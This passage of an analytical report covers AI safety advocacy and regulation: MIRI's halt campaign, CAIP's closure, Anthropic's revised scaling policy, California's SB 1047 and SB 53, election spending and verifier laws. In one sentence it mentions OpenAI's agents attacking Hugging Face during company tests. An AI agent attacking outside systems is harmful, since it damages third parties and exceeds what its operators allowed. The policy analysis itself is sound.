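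The book reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list. People as different as the economist Ben Bernanke, the actor Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon endorsed it. According to MIRI (2025), journalists were often polarised, with some calling it a must-read and others dismissing it. On the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace podcast *Will AI Kill us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), the host, Jon Bateman, called the book one of the most remarkable and important in years and warned listeners that its central idea was controversial.

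According to MIRI, several members of Congress said the book had a valuable effect on their thinking. MIRI doesn't name them, and it concedes that this effect may not lead to action. MIRI spent far more on producing and promoting the book than the book earned, so it at least wasn't a way to make money out of fear.

A separate technical governance team studies how a halt could be enforced. It has published a draft international agreement, studied whether governments could monitor the computing power that frontier AI needs, and taken part in working groups on the EU's code of practice for AI. Soares explained the basic idea in Exame's *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026). Training a frontier model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, so the United States and China could treat those chips like nuclear weapons material, with known locations and international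 monitoring. He thinks an agreement between those two countries would be enough to stop any company or third country from going ahead alone.

This work makes MIRI's demand for a worldwide halt harder to dismiss, because politicians will first ask how anyone could tell who was cheating. The team started from the conclusion that a halt is necessary, so its judgments of feasibility need close scrutiny. But its studies of chip monitoring are also useful to people who reject that conclusion. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, for example, wanted much the same tools for a much milder purpose.

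When MIRI announced its change of course, a reader of the update asked whether staff hired for their technical knowledge could do outreach. MIRI has since built a communications team of about seven, including Yudkowsky and Soares, and recruited from government. *MIRI Newsletter 124* (Stewart, 2025) introduces one recruit, a former Pakistan director at the White House National Security Council, and reports that MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons. In 2026 MIRI started a news channel, AI StopWatch.

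In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years. It raised $3.4 million, a little over half of its target, from about 350 donors and a matching grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that an anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million, about 61% of the $16.3 million total. MIRI expected to spend around $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, a category that now includes most of its governance work.

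### A lobbying group runs out of money

CAIP focused on Congress because Congress can overrule very rich companies and its laws tend to last. Its main proposal was a licensing system for advanced AI, with independent auditors to evaluate models, stronger hardware security, changes to liability law and emergency powers for the government. It knew this was ambitious, so each year it also promoted smaller measures. In 2025 these were whistleblower protection, cybersecurity and a requirement to plan for the risks of frontier models.

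In two years CAIP held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff. It also ran eight briefings that reached over 150 staffers, and hosted a day of demonstrations where safety researchers showed AI risks to guests including Representative Bill Foster. It endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the sponsors cited it in their press releases. A former staff member who wrote about the closure says congressional offices accepted CAIP's edits to three draft bills. One edit gave a safety office wider powers, and another protected the financial independence of safety officials.

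Those edits are the best evidence that CAIP changed anything, because the bill's drafts can be compared before and after. The other evidence is much weaker. CAIP endorsed Tom Kean Jr. for Congress, and he later sent AI companies a letter that echoed phrases from CAIP's survey of candidates, but he could have had the same concerns anyway. The former employee said "we don't really know" whether CAIP had an impact.

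In the same account, the former employee gives several reasons why funders lost interest. CAIP hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its leaders disagreed about how to pursue its mission, and two founding members left early. The former employee came to give these mistakes more weight after talking to people who knew the funders, but also argues that funders held advocacy groups to a standard that very few could meet and favoured projects with quick, visible results. Lobbyists have a harder time showing such results than research groups that publish papers, because a lobbyist may spend two years getting to know staffers before there is a bill to influence.

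### Three researchers for every advocate

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran CAIP, used its failure to argue against the whole field's priorities. He is also the critic who searched AI safety grantmakers' LinkedIn profiles for experience outside effective altruism. He argues that good policy ideas don't spread by themselves. He estimates that the average congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, and few staffers will spend it reading research. Most of that research is also far from being a bill that a legislator could introduce. Someone has to draft the bill, explain it to the right office and follow up repeatedly.

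Green-Lowe estimated that AI governance had three full-time-equivalent researchers for every full-time-equivalent advocate. His former colleague thinks five to one is closer, and adds that more than ten fellowships train AI safety researchers while none trains advocates.

A ratio like this depends heavily on how one classifies the staff. Suppose a field has 30 researchers and 10 advocates, but 10 of the researchers write reports that the advocates give to legislators. If those 10 count as advocates, the ratio falls from 3:1 to 1:1. The example is plausible, since CAIP's report writers had few meetings with officials but considered their work part of its advocacy. MIRI's technical governance team would be just as hard to classify.

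The funding estimates are even less certain. The former employee wrote that less than 3% of AI safety funding goes to advocacy, based on publicly listed grants and the opinion of someone who knows the field. The best guess was about $20 million out of $800 million a year. But funders don't publish every grant and may be especially quiet about political ones. An appendix gives a 90% range of 1–15%, or $8 million to $120 million of the same total. The estimate also covers only direct lobbying and similar work, so it leaves out most open letters and books.

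Even a 15% share for advocacy would leave far more for research, so the imbalance is probably real, but that doesn't mean the field should move money. A laboratory needs many people and expensive computing, while a few good lobbyists may be able to cover the committees that matter. The decision should depend on what another $1 million would achieve in each, which a head count doesn't measure.

### Why funders hesitate

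Some people think research has to come first. Thiergart, for example, wanted MIRI to work on how regulators could measure AI risk before it asked them to act on the measurements. A law that relies on a bad test could reassure everyone while doing nothing, and Congress rarely repeals laws. Advocates reply that the research will never be finished, and that anyone who sees a real chance of transformative AI within five years has too little time to wait for it. They could also reduce the danger of a bad law by adding an expiry date, as CAIP's former employee suggested.

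Funders also worry that weak advocates can make AI safety look like one party's cause or take up time that a better group would have used. The former employee doubts the second point, because a good event makes people more interested, and Foster has been to other AI safety events since CAIP's. But if a staffer has only half an hour a year for AI, by Green-Lowe's own estimate, one poor meeting uses all of it. Advocacy can increase that time over several years, but a staffer is unlikely to ask for another presentation after a confused one.

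Legal limits on lobbying also make advocacy harder to fund, because many foundations and donor-advised funds won't give to a 501(c)(4) at all. Some funders still support it. Coefficient Giving recommended a large grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, and SFF supported CAIP more than once. MIRI is a 501(c)(3), but this only "somewhat" limits its policy work because writing a bestselling book doesn't count as lobbying.

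Another argument for caution is that if advocates predict disaster to win a strict law and the next few models turn out harmless, officials may ignore them when the danger is real. CAIP asked for licensing when few members of Congress wanted it. That could have made its smaller proposals look moderate or the whole group look extreme, but its record is too short to tell which.

Some readers of the account suspected Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic had made the field reluctant to pay for campaigns against AI companies. The former employee didn't think profit played a role, but thought some funders considered lobbying premature because they trusted AI companies to behave responsibly. Moskovitz's gift to MIRI is good evidence against the simplest version of this suspicion, since MIRI wants governments to shut down the work that makes Anthropic valuable. SFF's support for CAIP is similar evidence,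 since Tallinn also invested in Anthropic.

MIRI also had advantages that had little to do with its message. It had existed for 25 years, and large gifts in 2020 and 2021 had spared it from fundraising while it changed direction. Its December donors included 155 who had given before, and they provided 62% of the money from individuals. CAIP had to build a team, a reputation and a donor base at the same time. A new advocacy group would probably need several years of guaranteed funding before its results could fairly show whether advocacy works.

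### Stop now, or promise to stop later

Advocates also disagree about what to ask for. MIRI's communications strategy is to persuade major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* reports that Soares would still allow narrow systems, such as AI for cancer research or safer self-driving cars. Others in the field preferred if-then commitments, which call for a pause only if a model becomes dangerous before the right safeguards are ready. The responsible scaling policies that METR helped design are an example.

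The strongest argument for a halt is that if-then commitments depend on a warning that may not come. Soares told Exame that today's AI systems are safe because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity. If that's right, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of what a system would do once it could succeed, and people wouldn't get a second attempt. Stopping early would give up some benefits, but it would avoid the risk of stopping too late, which could be fatal.

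Supporters of if-then commitments reply that most people don't share Soares's fears and won't vote for his remedy. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the first scaling policies and is now at Anthropic, argued in 2023 that someone who thinks AI is harmless can still agree to stop if tests show otherwise, because they expect never to have to. If-then commitments could therefore attract a much wider coalition than an immediate pause, and the coalition would already exist when the evidence arrived. Researchers could also study more capable models in the meantime, which Karnofsky thinks would make a later pause more valuable than one in 2023.

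A halt works only if governments adopt and enforce it. A conditional rule requires that too, along with tests that detect the danger in time.

| | Governments adopt it | Tests detect the danger in time | Governments enforce it | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt now | 10% | Not needed | 80% | 8% |
| Conditional rule, good tests | 40% | 70% | 50% | 14% |
| Conditional rule, poor tests | 40% | 30% | 50% | 6% |

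People who agree about the size of the risk could therefore still disagree about strategy if only some of them trust the tests. They could also disagree about the first column. Asking for a halt may change how willing governments are to adopt one.

### Anthropic drops its pledge

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the most important if-then commitment any company had made, its promise to pause training or delay a release whenever its models outran its safeguards. The new policy keeps a list of safeguards that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry, but the company no longer promises to pause alone if it lacks them. It promises regular public reports on its models' risks and a "roadmap" of safety goals that it may revise.

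GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* identifies two main justifications. One is a collective action problem, in which less careful companies would take the lead if Anthropic slowed down and others didn't. The other is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to notice danger, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force the company to stop.

Karnofsky led the work on the change and defended it at length. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. He also thinks some required safeguards were out of reach. Protecting a model from the best state-backed hackers, for instance, might have meant pausing for years.

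Karnofsky describes a "grey zone" in which a company can't show whether a model's risk is low or high. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened its safeguards because it could no longer show that a model's risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused in that position couldn't prove it had a good reason. Karnofsky expects that rivals would treat the pause as an opportunity and the public would see it as a false alarm.

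Critics were angry partly because Anthropic's staff had described the policy so differently. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reproduces a reply by Anthropic's Evan Hubinger to someone who thought the conditions for a pause were unclear. Hubinger called them "very clear" and quoted the policy's commitment to pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, says people had used the pledge to recruit worried researchers and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments might have accepted stricter rules.

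Anthropic's defenders point out that the policy always allowed revisions. It also had an escape clause, under which Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. But that clause applied only when Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small, and the new policy lets Anthropic reach a threshold first. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, so the critics are right that many people reasonably took the policy as a promise. But even Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to drop it, though he wanted the company to face consequences for having made the promise.

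In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Habryka argued that most of the AI safety field's people and money had gone into evaluators such as METR and Apollo, which would supply the "ifs", and into policies that would supply the "thens". In his view, neither had worked, so the field should tell policymakers directly that AI is advancing too fast. He wanted measures that slow companies down as soon as they take effect, such as liability for harm, limits on new data centres and taxes on chips, rather than a sudden pause.

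Karnofsky drew nearly the opposite lesson. He replied that political will to slow AI had been much weaker than he had hoped, which was even worse news for people who wanted an immediate pause than for him. In his view, testing models and adding safeguards to match had at least changed how companies behaved. His best example is Anthropic's protection against attempts to trick its models into helping with biological weapons, which he doubts the company would have built without the policy.

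Habryka's figures are guesses. He estimated that around 60% of talent and funding moved into this strategy, while others replied that much safety work had nothing to do with it and that evaluations were useful anyway. Both men were also judging political will in early 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. One critic had complained that Anthropic treated political will as outside its control, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, could help create it by saying publicly that a pause was possible and desirable. Amodei partly did so in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

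The episode is strong evidence against voluntary promises to stop, since the company most committed to the idea gave it up while its rivals kept going. It is weaker evidence against if-then laws, because a law would bind the rivals too and so remove Anthropic's main reason for backing out. The grey zone would remain, however, because a regulator would have as much trouble as Anthropic in proving that a model had become dangerous. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, thought it helped to have tried the idea voluntarily, because companies learned that it is very hard to set precise thresholds years in advance before a legislature had written bad ones into law.

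### Access, caveats and silence

Researchers who take up advocacy can lose their access to AI companies. Anthropic has little reason to give access to its offices and systems to someone who wants governments to shut it down. MIRI can be blunt because its arguments don't require access to unreleased models, but METR's work does. In the same comments, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, summed up its approach as "be boring and neutral and straightforward, aim to explain not persuade". Politicians may mind bluntness less than companies do. MIRI says its conversations with policymakers became more productive in the year it published its book, though it is not a neutral judge.

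Campaigners also tend to drop caveats. The title of MIRI's book omits the book's condition that the builders use something like current techniques. Soares told Exame that the title is like saying everyone will die if the bus goes over a cliff. There might be a tree on the way down, he argued, but it makes sense to stop the bus before debating the odds. Mint reports that Soares puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 50%, while Geoffrey Hinton has said around 10%. Both figures would justify drastic precautions, but an official who has seen only the title won't know that people who share MIRI's worry disagree so much about the size of the risk. CAIP's former employee had the same problem on a smaller scale, using 3% in the argument and giving a range of 1–15% in the appendix.

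Researchers who avoid advocacy can also fail officials by giving them a finding without explaining what follows from it. Karnofsky's long defence of Anthropic's new policy contains the sentence "We can't leave this up to the companies." One reader was dismayed to find it two-thirds of the way down, since it may be the essay's most important sentence for a legislator. A defender of Anthropic answered that the company was acting on it by publishing risk reports and inviting outside reviewers. But a busy staffer is unlikely to infer from a risk report that legislation is needed.

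A researcher can help officials without choosing the policy goal. MIRI's governance team plans to work out which steps governments could take at different levels of political will, including what legislation chip monitoring would need. That analysis could be useful both to an official who wants only better information about where advanced chips are and to one who wants a treaty.

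## From SB 1047 to audit laws: nonprofits as sponsors of legislation

AI safety groups have got further in Sacramento than CAIP did in Washington. The legislator who introduces a California bill is called its author. Often the bill also has a sponsor, an outside group that proposes it or leads the campaign for it. Committee reports name the sponsor, so anyone can find out who wanted a law. That makes sponsorship more open than RAND's drafting for the Biden White House, but opponents also learn whom to investigate.

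### SB 1047

In 2024 Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 proposed rules for AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test them for severe risks before release, hire an outside auditor every year and keep a "kill switch" to shut a model down. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the bill would also have made companies liable for harm their models caused. The bill's sponsors were the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the youth-led group Encode Justice (now Encode) and Economic Security California Action.

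The investor Marc Andreessen and the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li were among those who argued that the bill would stifle innovation (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI also opposed it, saying that such rules should come from the federal government. In *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, Zeff (2025) reports that some venture capital firms spread a misleading rumour that the bill would send start-up founders to jail.

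Both houses passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, quoted by The Hill, he argued that regulating only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill set strict standards by size, regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The sponsors' joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world.

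Newsom was right that a small model trained on, say, virus data could be dangerous. That is a reason to regulate small models as well as the largest ones, which usually reach new abilities first. The best-known hacks of 2026 came from the kind of model SB 1047 covered, but they happened during companies' own tests, so they don't show that the bill would have prevented them.

### Hendrycks and Gray Swan

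Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, had organised the extinction statement the year before. On 19 July 2024, Pirate Wires (2024) reported that he had also co-founded Gray Swan, which had launched publicly three days earlier. The company sold AI safety tools that looked well suited to producing the audit data SB 1047 would require. If the bill passed, Hendrycks could profit from a law that CAIS had helped to draft.

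Gray Swan replied that it wasn't an auditing company and wouldn't become one, and that its business didn't depend on the bill. It said Hendrycks would give up his entire stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser, to avoid "even the appearance of a financial conflict".

Astral Codex Ten, which sympathised with the sponsors, values the equity he gave away at about $20 million and says "trolls" invented the conflict of interest. The valuation is hard to verify because nobody knows what shares in such a new company are worth. The claim about trolls is wrong, because a conflict of interest requires only a tie that could reasonably appear to bias someone. Owning part of a company that tests AI while promoting a law that requires AI audits is clearly such a tie.

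There is no good evidence that Hendrycks wanted the law for the money. He gave up the shares and kept lobbying, whereas someone who mainly wanted to get rich would have kept the shares and dropped the lobbying. But he gave them up only after a critic had written about the stake, so the bill's opponents had a true and damaging story in the weeks before the final votes. He could have avoided this by selling before he started lobbying.

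### SB 53

Wiener returned with a narrower bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must also report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. SB 53 dropped SB 1047's kill switch, annual audit and new liability for harm. Encode and Economic Security California Action were sponsors again, joined by another nonprofit, the Secure AI Project.

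Several things probably helped SB 53 pass. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. The group, whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li, an opponent of SB 1047, recommended more transparency. Wiener based SB 53 on the group's report, which made the bill awkward for Newsom to reject. Anthropic endorsed it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later said that OpenAI hadn't opposed the bill and had only submitted comments on harmonising it with other standards. The leading companies already published safety frameworks, so compliance would cost them little.

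A dispute in February 2026 showed how much had been given up in SB 53. The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's own framework therefore required extra safeguards, which the company hadn't put in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if a model could also work by itself for long periods, and it cited its tests and internal experts as evidence that this one couldn't. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has no definitive way to measure that ability and relies on approximate tests. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said the framework didn't look ambiguous to him.

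The accusation was possible only because SB 53 had made the framework binding and public. But the law doesn't require an independent auditor to check compliance, and a watchdog can't see the test results behind a company's published documents.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

By then OpenAI and these groups were already involved in the same lawsuit. Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to become a more conventional company, and in 2025 OpenAI used the case to demand documents from nonprofits that had criticised the plan, including Encode, The Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute. Encode had supported Musk in a court filing. A sheriff's deputy served Calvin with the demand at his home while SB 53 was still before the legislature.

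Calvin made this public in October and accused OpenAI of intimidation. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, described a similar experience. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had spoken to about the restructuring. He said that if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him, he would have said no.

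Kwon answered that Encode had chosen to involve itself in the lawsuit and that OpenAI wanted to know who was behind its critics. He said it was standard procedure for a sheriff's deputy to serve the papers. A company in a lawsuit may reasonably ask whether its opponent is secretly paying for supposedly independent support. But OpenAI could have settled that question by requesting donor records, and a list of the journalists a watchdog has spoken to is much less relevant to it. The judge seemed to share this concern. According to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, the court first allowed OpenAI to look into Musk's plans for the company, but said in August that it was reconsidering after seeing how much OpenAI was asking for.

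Johnston had at that point avoided handing over most of the documents, but every insurer he approached for legal cover turned him down, at least one explicitly because of the dispute. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he said. Encode had about three people working on policy, so even a demand it could resist would take up a good part of its time.

Groups that sponsor laws should expect questions about their funding, though not always by subpoena. A full public list of donors would have made OpenAI's suspicion about Musk much harder to defend, but it wouldn't have stopped the company from asking.

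### The super PACs

The argument then moved to elections. In August 2025 Andreessen's investment firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other technology investors launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. It copied the cryptocurrency industry's successful network. It had one committee for Democrats, Think Big, and another for Republicans, American Mission. A separate nonprofit could run advertisements about AI policy without naming its donors. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the network raised $125 million by the end of 2025, including $25 million from Brockman and his wife.

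Leading the Future wants one light set of national rules to replace state laws. Its first major target was Alex Bores, who had written New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, and was running for Congress.

Public First, a rival network, supports candidates who want stricter rules. Scripps News reported in *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) that the network's central organisation had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. That organisation is a 501(c)(4), so it doesn't have to name its donors, even though its side wants AI companies to be more open. A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, campaigned against candidates it considered too close to the industry.

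The results, mostly from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, were:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Bores's primary in June | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Best-known success | Bores lost | Wiener and Manny Rutinel, author of Colorado's AI law, won |
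| Best-known failure | Darline Graham lost a Senate race in South Carolina | Bores lost |

Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so its 85% success rate may not mean it did better than Public First, which had a rate of 59%. If, for example, 40 of its 48 candidates were in safe seats and 38 of those won, an overall rate of 85% would mean it won only three of the eight races that were in doubt. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* relays a WIRED report that most of the group's candidates in competitive races lost.

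Public First can't claim that its money changed the outcome either. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes decisive Democratic wins across the country. Both networks largely stayed out of the general election. Rutinel had made his AI law central to his campaign and might have won without help. In the Bores race, where the two sides fought each other most directly, the side that spent nearly twice as much lost.

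The exit polls are probably more encouraging for advocates of regulation than the win rates. Two-thirds of voters told NBC that AI would do society more harm than good, and 56% in another exit poll called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their vote. Earlier polls had found that voters didn't rank AI among their main concerns. The newer question combined AI with data centres, which many people dislike because of their electricity bills, so some of the 56% may have no view on audits of frontier models.

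### Does company money cost trust?

A gift from Anthropic to Public First differs from one to METR because Public First supports candidates, whose positions voters can judge for themselves, rather than publishing measurements that readers have to take on trust. Without Anthropic's $40 million, Public First would have had only half as much money to compete with a network that had $125 million.

The gift still causes problems, including for groups that received none of it. In 2025, David Sacks and Kwon both suggested that safety advocates were serving themselves or billionaires behind the scenes. Encode could truthfully deny that Musk funded it. But the largest campaign for AI safety rules now openly depends on money from an AI company, and a legislator who hears METR and Public First ask for similar things may not know that METR refuses such money.

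Public First's support could also influence how the winners vote. Wiener and Rutinel wrote their state laws before Public First spent anything on their campaigns, so it was supporting views they already held. In Congress, though, they will vote on rules for Anthropic, and a member who hopes for the same support in two years has a reason to avoid rules Anthropic dislikes. Public First could show that it is more than Anthropic's political arm by backing a measure that Anthropic opposes. Until it does, observers have little way to tell whether it is campaigning for safety or for the rules Anthropic prefers.

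OpenAI has similar trouble because it now supports several audit measures while its president, Greg Brockman, helps fund a network that spent $8 million to defeat the legislator who wrote a state safety law. In September, Brockman dropped plans to give the network another $25 million. His donations are personal, but few voters will distinguish them from OpenAI's.

### The laws that create work for auditors

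While the networks fought over candidates, legislators wrote rules for the evaluators. Newsom signed two California laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, on 9 September 2026. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July, would set up two kinds of assessment.

| | Who must undergo it | Who does it | Who pays | Conflicts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1405 | Nobody; it covers anyone who audits compliance with state AI law | Auditors on a state register | The client | No interest likely to impair objectivity; no reviewing one's own work; no staff who ran the audited area at the client in the past year | Law; registration compulsory from 2029 |
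| SB 813 | Nobody; voluntary | Independent verification organisations chosen by the state | The client | AB 1405's rules apply to audits of legal compliance | Law; state must set up the system by 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act: annual audit | Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | A competent outside auditor | The developer; fee can't depend on the result | No financial interest on either side | Bill in committee |
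| FRONTIER Act: ongoing assessment | Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | A verifier licensed by the Department of Commerce | The developer hires the verifier | Must prove independence from the AI industry and report its funding | Bill in committee |

California's laws therefore regulate auditors without guaranteeing them any customers. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that companies may still want an audit because it can reduce their legal liability. Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year. His order raises the possibility of placing verifiers inside frontier AI companies, which Anthropic and OpenAI had just promised to do voluntarily. It also raises the possibility of a government-verified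 kill switch, two years after he vetoed a bill that included a kill switch.

METR advises companies on their safety policies. If it helped a company write a framework that SB 53 requires, AB 1405's ban on reviewing one's own work might prevent it from auditing the company's compliance with that framework. The wording on interests that impair objectivity could also cover close friendships, though regulators would have to decide.

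The FRONTIER Act's annual audit checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework. The Midas Project raised this question about GPT-5.3-Codex, and an auditor with access to records and staff could answer it. The ongoing assessment covers the harder question of whether the framework is good enough. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) treats a framework as good enough if its safeguards make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

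Suppose a model would bring $200 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes. At 3%, the expected loss is $300 billion and the model fails. Nobody can currently tell a 1% risk from a 3% risk, so the result would depend heavily on the verifier's judgement, which makes the verifier's independence very important.

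The bill would give verifiers much more power than they have under today's voluntary agreements. They could demand unredacted records and access to staff, and would have to describe any serious limits on their access. They would report at least every six months, to the government and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't hold back a bad report. If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could order the company to stop developing or using the model. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists fines of up to $10 million a day for ignoring such an order.

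According to the same summary, the bill would stop states from adding their own rules on these subjects and is aimed at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Advocates of regulation would therefore exchange state laws they have already won for a federal one that a later Congress could weaken. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that House leaders sent the bill to two committees on 23 July, with no further action by early September.

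### Who gains from the rules?

SB 813 is the strongest evidence for the suspicion that companies wrote the rules for their own benefit. As first drafted in 2025, it gave developers immunity from lawsuits over harm caused by a model if a private organisation had certified the model, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Someone injured by a certified model could have lost the right to compensation, and the certifier's income would have come from the companies it was protecting.

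By June 2026, SB 813 had become a plan for a state commission that would set safety standards for auditors to use. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, as the bill's sponsor, and records support from AI safety groups and opposition from technology trade associations. On 24 August, legislators removed the commission and made clear that no company had to hire a verifier. BSA, a software trade group, welcomed those changes but still opposed the bill. The industry groups that opposed SB 813 therefore seem to have influenced the final law at least as much as its sponsor did.

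Fathom takes no money from companies, including AI developers, so it has no obvious financial stake. But it is committed to the idea of a market of competing verifiers, and its reputation depends on that idea working. Fathom (2026) praised the FRONTIER Act for licensing several verifiers and letting the government revoke a licence when a verifier's work fails in practice.

Competition could make verifiers better, but it could also make them lenient, because each developer would choose its own verifier. The threat of losing a licence is a weak deterrent when disasters are rare. If a verifier's client runs a 2% risk of catastrophe each year, the chance of five years without one is about 90%, and the verifier's leniency may win it more clients during that time. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who works on AI policy in the House, wants the government to review the most advanced models itself and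 has said that third-party audits alone aren't enough. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) also doubts that the bill makes verification truly independent, and wants developers' decisions recorded when they are made so that auditors don't have to reconstruct them later.

Companies have supported parts of this system. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed compulsory independent evaluation on terms close to those it later gave METR. OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act's independent assessments but not the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Critics suspect that the largest companies want rules their smaller competitors can't afford to follow. The bill largely addresses this concern by requiring a licensed verifier only for developers that have spent at least $10 billion on AI. In *National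 AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a commentator who writes as amuseonx accepts that a start-up wouldn't face this requirement on its first day, but worries that a shortage of qualified verifiers would create long queues for growing companies.

Evaluators stand to gain more directly, since Apollo Research could earn fees and METR could get access that companies couldn't withdraw. Both groups were recommending outside assessment before these bills existed, and people who test models are best placed to know what a testing law needs. Legislators can use that knowledge safely if the groups disclose what they would earn. The new conflict rules don't require this disclosure. They apply to people who carry out audits, not to people who lobby for audit laws, so Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan wouldn't have broken any of them.

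The requirement to be independent of the AI industry could also exclude some of the field's best evaluators, depending on how the Department of Commerce interprets it. A strict reading might rule out Redwood, because of Coefficient Giving's link to Anthropic, and METR, because of its free credits. That would leave the work to large consulting firms, whose funding looks more independent but who sell many other services to technology companies.

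Regardless of who qualifies as a verifier, Congress could stop developers from choosing their own by turning the FRONTIER Act's registration fee into a common fund and letting the Department of Commerce assign verifiers.
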